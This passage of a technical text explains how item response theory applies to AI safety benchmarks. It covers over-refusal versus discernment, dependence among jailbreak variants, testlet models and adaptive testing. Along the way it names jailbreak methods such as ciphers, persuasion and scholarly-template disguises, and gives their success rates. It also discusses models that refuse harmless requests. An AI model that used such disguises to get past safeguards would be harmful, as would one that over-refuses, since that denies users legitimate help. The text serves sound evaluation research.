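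The number of language models also limits how much can be concluded from the smaller factors. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. Both conditions apply to some degree to Fonseca Rivera's pool, which has 192 models, 36 of them from Alibaba's Qwen family.

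### Harmful and harmless prompts in one benchmark

A single benchmark can also measure more than one trait, which an analysis of one score per benchmark would miss. To check for this, *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, fits a multidimensional item response model to the responses of 100 open-weight language models to more than 34,000 individual questions. The questions come from 16 benchmarks, ten on safety and six on general reasoning. Ai2 gave the method no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The method recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and it recovered the same two when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

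WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless ones that check for over-refusal. Scores on the harmful prompts correlated mainly with the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless ones correlated more with general reasoning. XSTest has about as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, and its scores correlated almost equally with safety (0.53) and reasoning (0.46), ignoring signs because the direction of a recovered dimension is arbitrary. A plausible explanation is that a model has to understand a question about killing a computer process to recognize that it is harmless.

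This seems to conflict with the finding that over-refusal is strictness in reverse, possibly because the two studies used different benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no benchmark of general reasoning, so their analysis was unlikely to identify any dimension as reasoning. Ai2 included six, but no large benchmark devoted to over-refusal. Answering harmless requests probably depends on both a willingness to answer and an ability to understand, and the mix of benchmarks affects which of them stands out. Ai2 warns that other benchmarks could reveal other dimensions, and notes that all the models in its study date from March 2025 or earlier.

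Ai2 also found that scores on two safety tests track general reasoning more than safety. Scores on BBQ, which tests reliance on social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Scores on WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, because WMDP counts not knowing the answer as the safe result. An index that averages BBQ and WMDP with jailbreak tests would reward reasoning through BBQ and penalize it through WMDP.

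The two-dimensional IRT model correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% when assuming that each AI model does as well on every question as on the benchmark overall. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking AI models on held-out questions.

### Separate abilities for ordinary and adversarial items

The example of models F and G treated resistance to disguises as a trait of its own. Stanford AIMS Lab sets out a general form of this idea, in which each language model has a standard ability, for ordinary tasks, and an adversarial ability, for resisting attacks:

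P(success) = σ(a_std θ_std + a_adv θ_adv − b).

An ordinary question has a large a_std and an a_adv near zero, while an attack has a large a_adv and an a_std that may be small or moderate. The correlation between the two abilities across models shows whether adversarial robustness is distinct from standard ability. The textbook illustrates this with simulated models whose abilities were set to correlate only weakly, so the example is not evidence about real models.

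For some attacks, a_std should even be negative. If a request is written in an invented code, only a model capable enough to decode it can comply. With a single θ, a weaker model's failure to understand the request would count as robustness. WMDP shows the same reversal, with better reasoners getting lower scores.

Two studies suggest that models that refuse plain harmful requests generally also resist jailbreaks and stylistic disguises. In Ai2's results, the jailbreak benchmarks WildJailbreak, JailbreakTrigger and Do-Anything-Now correlated with the safety dimension at 0.88 to 0.91 in absolute value. HarmBench and StrongReject, which mostly test harmful requests without a jailbreak, correlated with it at 0.90 and 0.84. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the benchmark of stylistic changes also grouped with HarmBench. Resisting jailbreaks could still be a separate trait, because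 two scores that each correlate at 0.90 with a third can correlate at as little as 0.62 with each other.

### A model that refuses everything

A language model that refuses every request, even one for a soup recipe, responds safely to every harmful prompt, so no other model can have a higher θ. The maximum likelihood estimate of its θ under the Rasch model is infinite, and software reports a finite value only if it uses a prior that makes extreme values unlikely. Yet the language model cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

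To see what a test of harmful prompts can reveal about such a model, split refusal into two traits. Strictness, s, is a general tendency to refuse, and discernment, d, is the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Strictness makes refusal more likely for both kinds of request, while discernment makes it more likely for harmful requests and less likely for harmless ones:

log-odds of refusing a harmful request = d + s − b

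log-odds of answering a harmless request = d − s − b.

Suppose model H has caution s = 3 and judgement d = 0, while model J has s = 0 and d = 3. On items of difficulty b = 0, both refuse 95% of harmful requests, but J answers 95% of harmless requests and H answers only 5%. Responses to harmful requests depend only on the sum d + s, so they fit a one-trait model perfectly, and no factor analysis of them could separate the two traits. A test can therefore be strictly unidimensional without showing whether its one trait is judgement or caution.

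The correlation between models' abilities on harmful and harmless requests gives a rough estimate of how much the models differ in strictness and how much in discernment. If the two traits are independent across models and count equally on both kinds of item, a correlation of −0.7 means that strictness accounts for about 85% of the variance on harmful requests. The observed correlations with OR-Bench-Hard were close to −0.7. The assumptions are crude, but they would have to be badly wrong for discernment to be the main source of difference between these models. An experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they told models to behave with maximum caution on every item, estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 logits, although such an instruction should add little discernment.

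An evaluator who only wants to forecast how often attacks succeed can count strictness as robustness, because an attacker will get nothing from a model that refuses everything, and the model's high θ predicts that correctly. This reasoning doesn't hold if θ is meant to show that a developer has built a model with better judgement, or if a high θ makes a model look preferable for use. Stanford AIMS Lab counts over-refusal as a systematic influence on the score that is unrelated to what the test should measure, so it wants harmless prompts in every adversarial evaluation.

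### When the best amount lies in the middle

Every curve so far is based on the assumption that more of the trait is better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this holds for capabilities but often fails for *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A model can choose badly by being reckless and going for the $500, or by being overcautious and taking the $10.

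They replace the single difficulty with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The resulting curve rises and then falls as the trait increases. The constant A raises the peak, which is halfway between the limits, to 1. A further adjustment makes the slopes steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance of success stays near 50% at each limit. If b_u goes to infinity, more of the trait never lowers the chance of success, and the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. Psychometricians have used related *unfolding* models for decades to measure attitudes, where a moderate person may reject statements from both extremes.

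A clearly harmful request has only a lower limit on strictness, since a model cannot refuse it too firmly, and a harmless request has only an upper limit. A test made up only of harmful requests therefore does not penalize excess strictness. Suppose half the items are harmful with a lower limit of −2 and half are harmless with an upper limit of 2. A model with strictness 0 handles 88% of each kind appropriately. A model with strictness 4 handles 99.8% of the harmful requests but 12% of the harmless ones, or 56% overall. Borderline requests require the full hill-shaped curve, because the best response may be to give general information and withhold the operational details.

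The evidence for the hill-shaped model comes from propensities other than refusal. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push twelve language models to different degrees in either direction, and the estimated propensities correlated with the push at 0.9 or more in most cases. Adding propensities to capabilities also improved predictions of success on held-out benchmarks, but only by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to a general set of propensities, so that different evaluations can use the same scales.

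Traits are also harder to count when scores peak at a middle level of a trait. Factor analysis assumes that scores rise or fall steadily with each factor, so it tends to produce two factors when a single trait of this kind generated the data. A second factor in a safety suite therefore doesn't prove that there is a second trait.

### One trait within a narrow domain

Defenders of a single θ can accept all this for a broad suite and still claim that a narrow one is essentially unidimensional, since that claim doesn't require truthfulness and jailbreak resistance to share a scale. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one common competence, and they fit each benchmark separately. Zhang and colleagues found one dominant factor in a set of multilingual jailbreaks whose prompts are all harmful.

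HarmBench is a good test of this reply because its items are all supposed to measure the refusal of harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed the responses of 81 language models to 398 HarmBench items, using data from Stanford's public leaderboard, HELM Safety. Three other datasets on the leaderboard were too easy to analyze, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The 398 HarmBench items consist of 199 standard items, which make a direct request, 99 contextual items, which embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics.

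A model with a separate trait for each of the three types predicted held-out responses better than any one-trait model. It typically gave the actual response a probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best one-trait model. The paper also reports a far worse result for the one-trait two-parameter model, but that result is probably unreliable. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so its best fit to the training data cannot be worse than the Rasch model's. The reported fit was much worse, which suggests that the software failed to find a good solution. This problem doesn't affect the 77% and 72% figures, which both come from Rasch models.

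Copyright is the clearest outlier, correlating at 0.45 with the standard trait and 0.60 with the contextual trait. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song depends mostly on what a model memorized in training. A model that never learned the lyrics passes without refusing. Ai2 likewise found that HarmBench's copyright items aligned much less with safety than its other items did.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, most of the advantage disappeared. Separate traits for standard and contextual requests still predicted better in all five random splits of the data, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. In the three-trait model, the standard and contextual traits correlated at 0.785, which is high enough for a single trait to sort models into broad groups of more and less robust. But nearly 40% of the variance in one trait is unexplained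 by the other, so two models with similar scores on direct requests can differ noticeably when the same kind of request is placed in a scenario. If an evaluator fits a single θ to both, contextual items will seem unusually hard for some models and unusually easy for others.

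## Local independence: when variants of one request are not separate evidence

Item response models also assume *local independence*, meaning that once a language model's robustness is fixed, its response to one item carries no information about its response to another. For two items,

P(both safe | θ) = P(item 1 safe | θ) × P(item 2 safe | θ),

where the bar means "given". Over a whole test, the chance of a particular pattern of responses is the product of the chances of the individual responses. The software that estimates θ and b depends on this, because it multiplies one probability per cell to get the probability of the whole table.

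Responses to two items can correlate across models even when local independence holds. Suppose half the models are robust (θ = 2), half are weak (θ = −2), and both items have difficulty 0. A robust model answers each item safely 88% of the time and a weak model 12%. Under local independence, a robust model answers both safely 78% of the time and a weak model 1%, so about 40% of all models answer both safely. If responses to the two items were uncorrelated across models, the figure would be 25%. The differences in θ explain all of this correlation. Now suppose item 2 is a copy of item 1 with a spelling mistake. A robust model that answers item 1 safely will nearly always answer item 2 safely, so it answers both safely close to 88% of the time. The extra ten points or so come from something the two items share that θ does not capture.

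Anything two items share beyond θ can be described as another trait, so strictly speaking a test is unidimensional when a single θ makes its items locally independent. In practice, unidimensionality and local independence fail on different scales. The copyright trait in HarmBench covered 100 items, while a model's peculiar reaction to one phishing request may cover only the ten rewordings of that request. Stout's essential unidimensionality tolerates such small traits, so a test can meet his standard and still provide much less evidence than the same number of independent items would.

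### Shared requests and shared templates

Local independence fails when one model departs from what θ and b predict in the same direction on several items. A request that is hard for every model does not violate it, because the request's difficulty b already accounts for that. Adversarial test sets are prone to this failure. A model whose safety training covered a certain topic may refuse every rewording of a request on that topic, and a model vulnerable to a certain disguise may comply with every request that uses it.

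Many test sets apply the same perturbations to every request, which statisticians call a *crossed design*. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) starts with 440 unsafe instructions, ten on each of 44 topics. It then applies 20 linguistic changes to each instruction, including slang, misspellings, persuasion techniques, ciphers and translations, which produces 8,800 more prompts. Each request therefore has 21 versions, and each change appears in 440 prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed 438 SORRY-Bench items, which suggests that they used only the original instructions and so avoided the dependence between versions.

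For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from an existing benchmark, AILuminate, in five styles, such as a theological debate or a stream-of-consciousness memoir. They then put each rewritten request into a template for its style that asks the model to do a scholarly task, such as resolving the debate and deriving a modern protocol from it. Across 31 models, the original requests had an attack success rate of about 4%, while the rates for the five styles ranged from 37% to 65%. Two items can share a request or a template, so their results may not be independent. The paper reports 7,047 items but not the number of distinct requests behind them, which a reader would need to judge how much separate evidence the items provide.

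The dataset in Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* combines 50 requests from AdvBench with 113 automatically generated attack programs, so a single request can appear in 113 prompts. The 50 requests may also be similar to one another. Labelbox's *The AI Safety Illusion* reports that over 70% of AdvBench prompts have a similarity score above 0.9, and that more than 11% are near-duplicates with a score above 0.99.

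### How much evidence 200 items contain

The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss of precision, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models. If items come in clusters of m, and two items in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose an evaluation has 20 requests in 10 variants each, and the residuals (the parts of the responses that θ and b do not predict) correlate at 0.3 within a request. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 items carry as much information as about 54 independent ones (200 / 3.7), and the true standard error is about 1.9 times the reported one (√3.7).

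If every item's difficulty equals the model's robustness, a Rasch analysis of 200 items gives a standard error of 0.14 logits for θ, but the true standard error is 0.27. The reported 95% confidence interval would therefore contain the model's true robustness only about 69% of the time.

Adding variants does little to help, as the following table shows for the same correlation of 0.3.

| Requests | Variants of each | Items | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
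|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.7 | 108 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |

However many variants the evaluator writes, 20 requests can never be worth more than 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent items.

Shared templates further reduce the effective number of items. If the 20 items under each perturbation also have a residual correlation of 0.1, the design effect becomes 1 + 9 × 0.3 + 19 × 0.1 = 5.6, and the 200 items are equivalent to 36 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when a cluster is large. In a design the size of SORRY-Bench (9,240 prompts), a hypothetical correlation of 0.3 within requests and 0.05 within perturbations would leave the equivalent of about 320 independent items, mostly because each perturbation covers 440 prompts.

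To check whether a correlation of 0.3 is realistic, we can use *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which measured the effect of clustering on three ordinary benchmarks. The closest to a perturbation design is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Adjusting for clusters made the standard error on MGSM 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. The ratio was 3.05 on a reading test with many questions per passage and 1.10 on another reading test. But these correlations partly reflect that some questions are harder than others in every language, which an item response model would assign to b. The residual correlation on MGSM is therefore probably below 0.28.

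The purpose of the test also determines whether dependence counts as an error. If an evaluator cares only about these 20 requests, they are not a sample from a larger population, and the ordinary standard error is roughly right. Miller instead treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population, and any claim about a model's general robustness requires that assumption.

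Clustered standard errors are an easy correction for an attack success rate, but they are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal 5% false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that intervals based on clustered standard errors fail on small evaluations, and that a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters does better. Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster, so 40 responses to one item do not count as 40 items.

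### Why near-duplicates can look like the best items

Dependence also biases the discrimination estimates. Suppose most items have a loading of 0.5 on the trait, so that any two correlate at 0.25, while ten rewordings of one request correlate at 0.25 with the other items but at 0.8 with one another. The rewordings would need loadings of 0.5 to reproduce the 0.25 correlations, but about 0.9 to reproduce the 0.8 correlations. A single-trait IRT model therefore gives them loadings somewhere in between, which rise with the number of rewordings. In the extreme, θ becomes a measure of how models react to that one request.

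If the rewordings end up with loadings of 0.7, their discrimination a rises from about 1.0 to 1.7. An item's contribution to the precision of θ, its *Fisher information*, is

information = a² P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of a safe response. The rewordings therefore seem nearly three times as informative as they are.

An *adaptive test* picks each item according to the responses so far. Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both choose the item with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of θ. This rule would pick an inflated item early, and would probably pick its near-duplicates next because their a and b are almost the same. Each near-duplicate would count for its full information, even though the model has in effect already answered it. Spagliardi and colleagues based their procedure on *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which assumes local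 independence when it estimates the item parameters. One of their methods for choosing a fixed subset spreads the items over four levels of difficulty, but rewordings of one request can fall into different levels. Allowing only one item per request would be a more direct safeguard.

The results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are consistent with the worry about redundant items but don't confirm it. Ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Redundant items would produce this pattern, but the advantage would also shrink without them, because larger random samples estimate the full score more accurately. Recovering the full score is also a weak check because the full benchmark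 contains the same near-duplicates.

Psychologists have seen this inflation in real data. In a survey of adolescents' health complaints in 46 countries, feeling low, irritability and nervousness provided the most information in most countries, and *Item response theory and differential test functioning analysis of the HBSC-Symptom-Checklist* attributes part of this to local dependence. Local dependence does not always distort the estimates, though. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* found signs of dependence in 10% of item pairs, but removing the worst items hardly changed the parameters of the rest, which correlated above 0.99 with the original estimates.

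### Finding dependent items with Yen's Q3

The standard check is a statistic called *Q3*, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. The analyst first fits the item response model and computes a residual for every cell of the table, the observed response minus the predicted chance of a safe one. A model with a predicted chance of 70% has a residual of 0.3 if it responds safely and −0.7 if it does not. Q3 for two items is the correlation of their residuals across all the models:

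Q3 = correlation(x₁ − P₁, x₂ − P₂).

Two rewordings that surprise the analyst on the same models, in the same direction, have a high Q3.

Many analysts flag item pairs with a Q3 above 0.2. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) tested this cutoff with simulations in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*. According to *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, they found that no single value suits every test, but that 0.2 above the average Q3 is a fairly stable guide. The cutoff is measured from the average because Q3 tends to be slightly negative even when the items are independent, at about −1/(n − 1) for n items. This happens because θ is estimated from the same responses used to calculate the residuals, which pulls the residuals in opposite directions.

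The average Q3 is useless as a test of local independence because, under the Rasch model, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ makes each respondent's residuals add up to zero. For n items, this keeps the average near −1/(n − 1) however strongly some pairs depend on each other. For a 55-item questionnaire given to women with breast cancer, *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* reports an average Q3 of −0.016, close to the −0.019 expected for independent items. Yet the pair asking about numbness at rest and during activity had an adjusted Q3 of 0.70.

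When there are few models, checking each pair separately flags many pairs by chance. The 200 items of the earlier example form 19,900 pairs, of which only 900 share a request. If all the items were independent, about 1,200 pairs would still have a Q3 above 0.2 with 60 models, and about 56 would with 192 models. Comparing the average Q3 of the 900 pairs that share a request with the average of the other 19,000 is much more reliable. The evaluator can do the same for pairs that share a perturbation.

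### Giving each cluster its own term

Reading tests often have several questions about one passage. Psychometricians call such a bundle a *testlet*, and they model the dependence with an extra term. For language model m and a variant of request r, the log-odds of a safe response become

θₘ − b + uₘᵣ.

The term uₘᵣ is the model's own shift on that request, shared by all the variants. If a model is unusually firm about phishing, its u for the phishing request is positive, and it is more likely to refuse all ten variants. The analyst assumes that the shifts average zero across models and estimates their variance. A variance of zero gives the Rasch model. A larger variance increases the standard error of θ, because ten refusals of one request no longer count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

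*Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence* describes a variance of 0.5 as a moderate effect. For items that a model has an even chance of answering safely, this corresponds to a residual correlation of only about 0.10. The 200 items would then provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 requires a variance of about 2.3, so the dependence in the earlier example is strong by the standards of educational tests. Near-copies of an attack could plausibly reach that level, but more thoroughly disguised variants may not.

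The *bifactor model* is more flexible. It gives each item one discrimination for the general trait and another for its cluster:

log-odds of a safe response = aθₘ + s·uₘᵣ + d,

where d is the item's easiness and s is how strongly it depends on the request's own factor. A misspelled request might have a large s. A cipher that hides the topic might have a small one, because the model cannot apply what it learned about a topic it fails to recognize. The cost is a restrictive assumption. As *Calibrating the Test of Relational Reasoning* explains, analysts must assume that the cluster factors are unrelated to one another and to the general trait, or they cannot estimate the model. Two different phishing requests would obviously violate this.

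Ordinary testlet models also place each item in only one cluster, but an item in a crossed design belongs to both a request and a perturbation. The analyst therefore needs both uₘᵣ and the earlier term δ, a model's response to a particular perturbation. Leaving out either one understates the uncertainty. For simple clusters, *An Extension of Testlet-Based Equating to the Polytomous Testlet Response Theory Model* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that testlet models were consistently more accurate than models without the extra term on tests built from testlets.

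### Looking for clusters nobody specified

Testlet and bifactor models only work if the analyst knows which items belong together. The *latent space item response model*, which places language models and items on a shared two-dimensional map, can reveal groupings that nobody anticipated. The log-odds fall with the distance between model and item:

θₘ − b − distance(m, i).

The method places items near each other on a map if the same models do unexpectedly well on them. *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (2020) introduced the method and tested it on simulated responses from 200 people to 14 items. When the data followed the Rasch model, everything gathered near the center of the map. When the researchers built strong dependence into two sets of seven items, the sets were clearly separated.

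In November 2026, *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* applied the method to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Many items clustered on the map by their correct answer. The researchers measured how often an item's ten nearest neighbors from the same task shared its answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yes/No questions scored 0.96, True/False questions 0.89 and questions with lettered options 0.37.

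On a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. When the researchers gave each model a separate term for each correct answer, the score for Yes/No questions fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the terms could differ by task. The scoring method also affected how items grouped. In a separate experiment with up to 18 models and four benchmarks, items grouped more strongly by answer when the evaluator scored the option's letter than when it scored the option's text, even with the same prompt.

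These terms changed the ranking a lot. Two models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but removing the estimated effect of the answers moved one from 396th place to 814th and the other from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking was not clearly better. In the four-benchmark experiment, adjusting the letter-scored results for a preference for certain letters lowered their rank correlation with the text-scored results from 0.98 to 0.88. Estimating a nuisance effect and subtracting it is therefore not a substitute for using an evaluation that avoids the effect.

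BIG-Bench Hard measures capability, so the study provides no direct evidence about attacks. But safety tests have a close counterpart to the Yes/No pattern. A model that refuses everything passes every harmful item and fails every harmless one, so a map of both kinds of item would probably separate them. In a crossed design, the map could also show whether items group mainly by request or by disguise, which would indicate the terms to include in the item response model.

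### Conversations in which each turn depends on the last

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker sends a series of messages and adapts each one to the model's previous reply. The chance of a given series of responses is then

P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) × …,

and not the product of separate chances that local independence requires. A model that has already explained half of a procedure may find it natural to continue, while a model that refuses may cause the attacker to change tactics. A testlet term cannot represent this, since it shifts all the turns equally and ignores their order. The later messages also differ from model to model, so "turn 3" is not the same item for everyone. Galisai and colleagues avoid these problems by allowing only a single message per attack.

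The simplest remedy is to score the whole conversation as one item, counted as safe only if the model never gives the harmful content. A hundred conversations of five turns then count as 100 items, not 500. The evaluator can keep more information by recording the number of turns before the model gives the harmful content, from 0 to 5, where 5 means it never does. This follows a proposal by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, described in *Testlet-Based Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, to treat a testlet of four questions as a single item with five possible scores and fit an item response model for ordered scores. The same method works for ten rewordings of one request, but it doesn't preserve which rewordings succeeded, so anyone studying the perturbations themselves can't use it.

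An item of this kind includes the harmful goal, the attacker's strategy, and the maximum number of turns. Raising the limit from five turns to twenty makes the item harder, much as extra attempts raise an attack success rate, so the evaluator must use the same limit for every model. Conversations that pursue the same goal still form a cluster, which needs its own term in the IRT model.

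## Parameter invariance: whether an attack keeps its difficulty

Item response models also assume *parameter invariance*, meaning that an item keeps its difficulty and discrimination regardless of which language models are tested or when. The zero point of the difficulty scale is a convention, so an analyst has to align the zero points before comparing estimates from two separate samples of models. After that, the estimates of difficulty, b, should differ only by chance.

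The comparison of models A and B assumed that each attack was equally difficult for both. Both models received the estimate θ = 0 because the hard attacks had b = 0 for both. Suppose B's developer had trained it on those hard attacks, making them one logit easier for B alone to resist. B would then give about 78 safe responses instead of 59, and an evaluator using the old difficulties would put it at θ ≈ 1. The estimate would look like a general gain in robustness, although B had improved only on the attacks it was trained on. If difficulties shift like this, an evaluator can't use them to compare models that faced different attacks.

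### Calibrating attacks on few models

A difficulty can seem to change simply because the first estimate was poor. If the models' θ values are known, the standard error of b in the Rasch model is

SE(b) = 1 / √(N P(1 − P)),

where N is the number of models and P the share that answer safely. Adding more items does not help. Human tests typically have thousands of test-takers, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note. With 2,000 respondents, half of whom answer safely, the standard error is 0.04 logits. With the 192 models in their own study it is 0.14, and with 29 models, the smallest pool that Spagliardi and colleagues used, it is 0.37. If 95% of the models answer safely, the last two figures rise to 0.33 and 0.85.

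Discrimination is harder to estimate, and its estimate can even be infinite. If five models with θ = −0.5 all fail an item and five with θ = 0.5 all answer it safely, the two-parameter model with b = 0 gives this exact pattern a probability of σ(a/2)^10, which is 1% at a = 1, 28% at a = 4 and 94% at a = 10. The probability keeps rising with a, so the maximum likelihood estimate of a is infinite. Yet the item may have ordinary discrimination, since ten responses can split this perfectly by chance. Perfect splits are especially likely when most models are safe, because an item that only one model fails splits the sample perfectly if that model is the least robust.

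Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors that make extreme values unlikely, because without them their software reached its iteration limit on most benchmarks before the estimates settled. With the priors, every estimate is finite, but if an item splits the sample perfectly, the prior largely determines how steep that item's curve is.

In the split-half check, the items with the highest discrimination estimates in one half of the models had much lower estimates in the other half, although the drop was smaller with priors. Selecting the highest estimates also selects the largest upward errors, which don't recur in a second sample. But the models were split at random, so models from the same developer probably landed in both halves. The check therefore measures noise in the estimates and gives little evidence of whether an item keeps its parameters in a different population of models. Calibrating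 on older models and testing on newer ones would be a harder test.

The choice of software matters too. Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation methods in their simulations:

- Marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, averages over an assumed distribution of θ.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameter values.
- Variational inference, which Spagliardi and colleagues used, is a faster approximation to the same thing.
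- The fourth method uses a neural network. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), which applies it to AI benchmarks, argues that traditional methods struggle with the scale of modern datasets.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could be unreliable with few models. An evaluator with thousands of items and a few dozen models may therefore have no dependable option.

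Collecting many responses per item can partly make up for having few models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) simulated models answering 100 questions. When the software received each model's probability of success on each question, two models were enough to recover the Rasch parameters almost perfectly. With single responses, the paper reports that the Rasch model needs at least 64 models, and the two-parameter model needs about 128 to match its probability-based version. These minimums are low, since 64 models still leave a standard error of at least 0.25 logits by the formula above. More importantly, the simulated models followed the item response model exactly, so each question was equally difficult for all of them. Real models may not behave this way, so an attack's difficulty estimated from two of them may not hold for others.

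### Respondents that are nearly the same model

Many of the models in these samples are closely related, so the samples provide less evidence than their size suggests. The 61 respondents in the study by Zhang and colleagues are 16 base models run with different randomness settings. Two configurations of the same base model differed in θ by 0.04 on average. Configurations of different base models differed by 0.47, even though the comparison included only pairs with nearly equal jailbreak success rates. The 61 respondents therefore provide little more evidence about models in general than 16 independent models would, and standard errors that treat them as independent are too small by a factor of about two. But when Zhang and colleagues refitted their model to the 16 base models alone, none moved by more than one place in the ranking.

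The pool of 192 models is more varied, but it includes many Qwen models and two catalog entries that appear to serve identical weights. Related models can share weaknesses that θ does not capture. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to multiple-choice answers and correlated the residuals of 276 pairs of models. The two highest correlations were between two Phi models and between two Llama models. If attacks behave the same way, any attack that Qwen models handle badly will get a high difficulty estimate in a pool with many of them.

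A more varied pool of models may not be enough. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in rough numerical estimates correlated strongly across models. Pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. The paper lists similar training text among the possible causes. Neither study used attacks, but if current models share weaknesses, difficulties estimated from even a diverse sample of them apply only to the current generation.

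### What adaptive tests save

An adaptive test relies directly on invariance because the evaluator estimates each item's a and b on one set of models, freezes them, and uses them to choose and score items for a new model. Spagliardi and colleagues tested this procedure on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and ranked the ten using a few adaptively chosen items. They then compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of randomly chosen items.

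| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Adaptive testing reduced the number of items needed by 99.9% on AIR-Bench and by 80% to 95% on three other benchmarks. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, 3,000 adaptive items gave a correlation of only 0.82, while about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90. SafetyBench had only 19 calibration models for more than 11,000 items, and a rule that selects the items with the highest estimated discriminations will also select those with the largest errors. That may explain the poor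 result, although WMDP also had only 19 calibration models and adaptive selection did slightly better than random selection there.

The held-out models came from the same pool as the calibration models, so the savings apply to models of that kind. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item parameters are specific to the models evaluated, not intrinsic properties of the items, so an adaptive test calibrated this year could pick the wrong items for next year's models.

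Spagliardi and colleagues found that θ agrees closely with the raw safety score. This is a useful check on the software, but it does not validate the trait, because any number that rises with the share of safe responses would pass. WMDP passed too, although a model scores high on it when it lacks the biology knowledge. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, no purely statistical procedure can establish whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

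### How much the ceiling hides

The stronger claim for θ is that it separates models with nearly equal raw scores, such as the 67 models on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark whose estimates range from 1.19 to 6.06. We can use Fisher information, which is a²P(1 − P) for one item, to judge how much of that range is reliable. The standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information. For 1,000 identical items with a = 1, this error grows quickly as raw scores approach the ceiling.

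| Unsafe responses | Share safe | θ − b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 95.7% | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 4.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5.8 | 0.58 |
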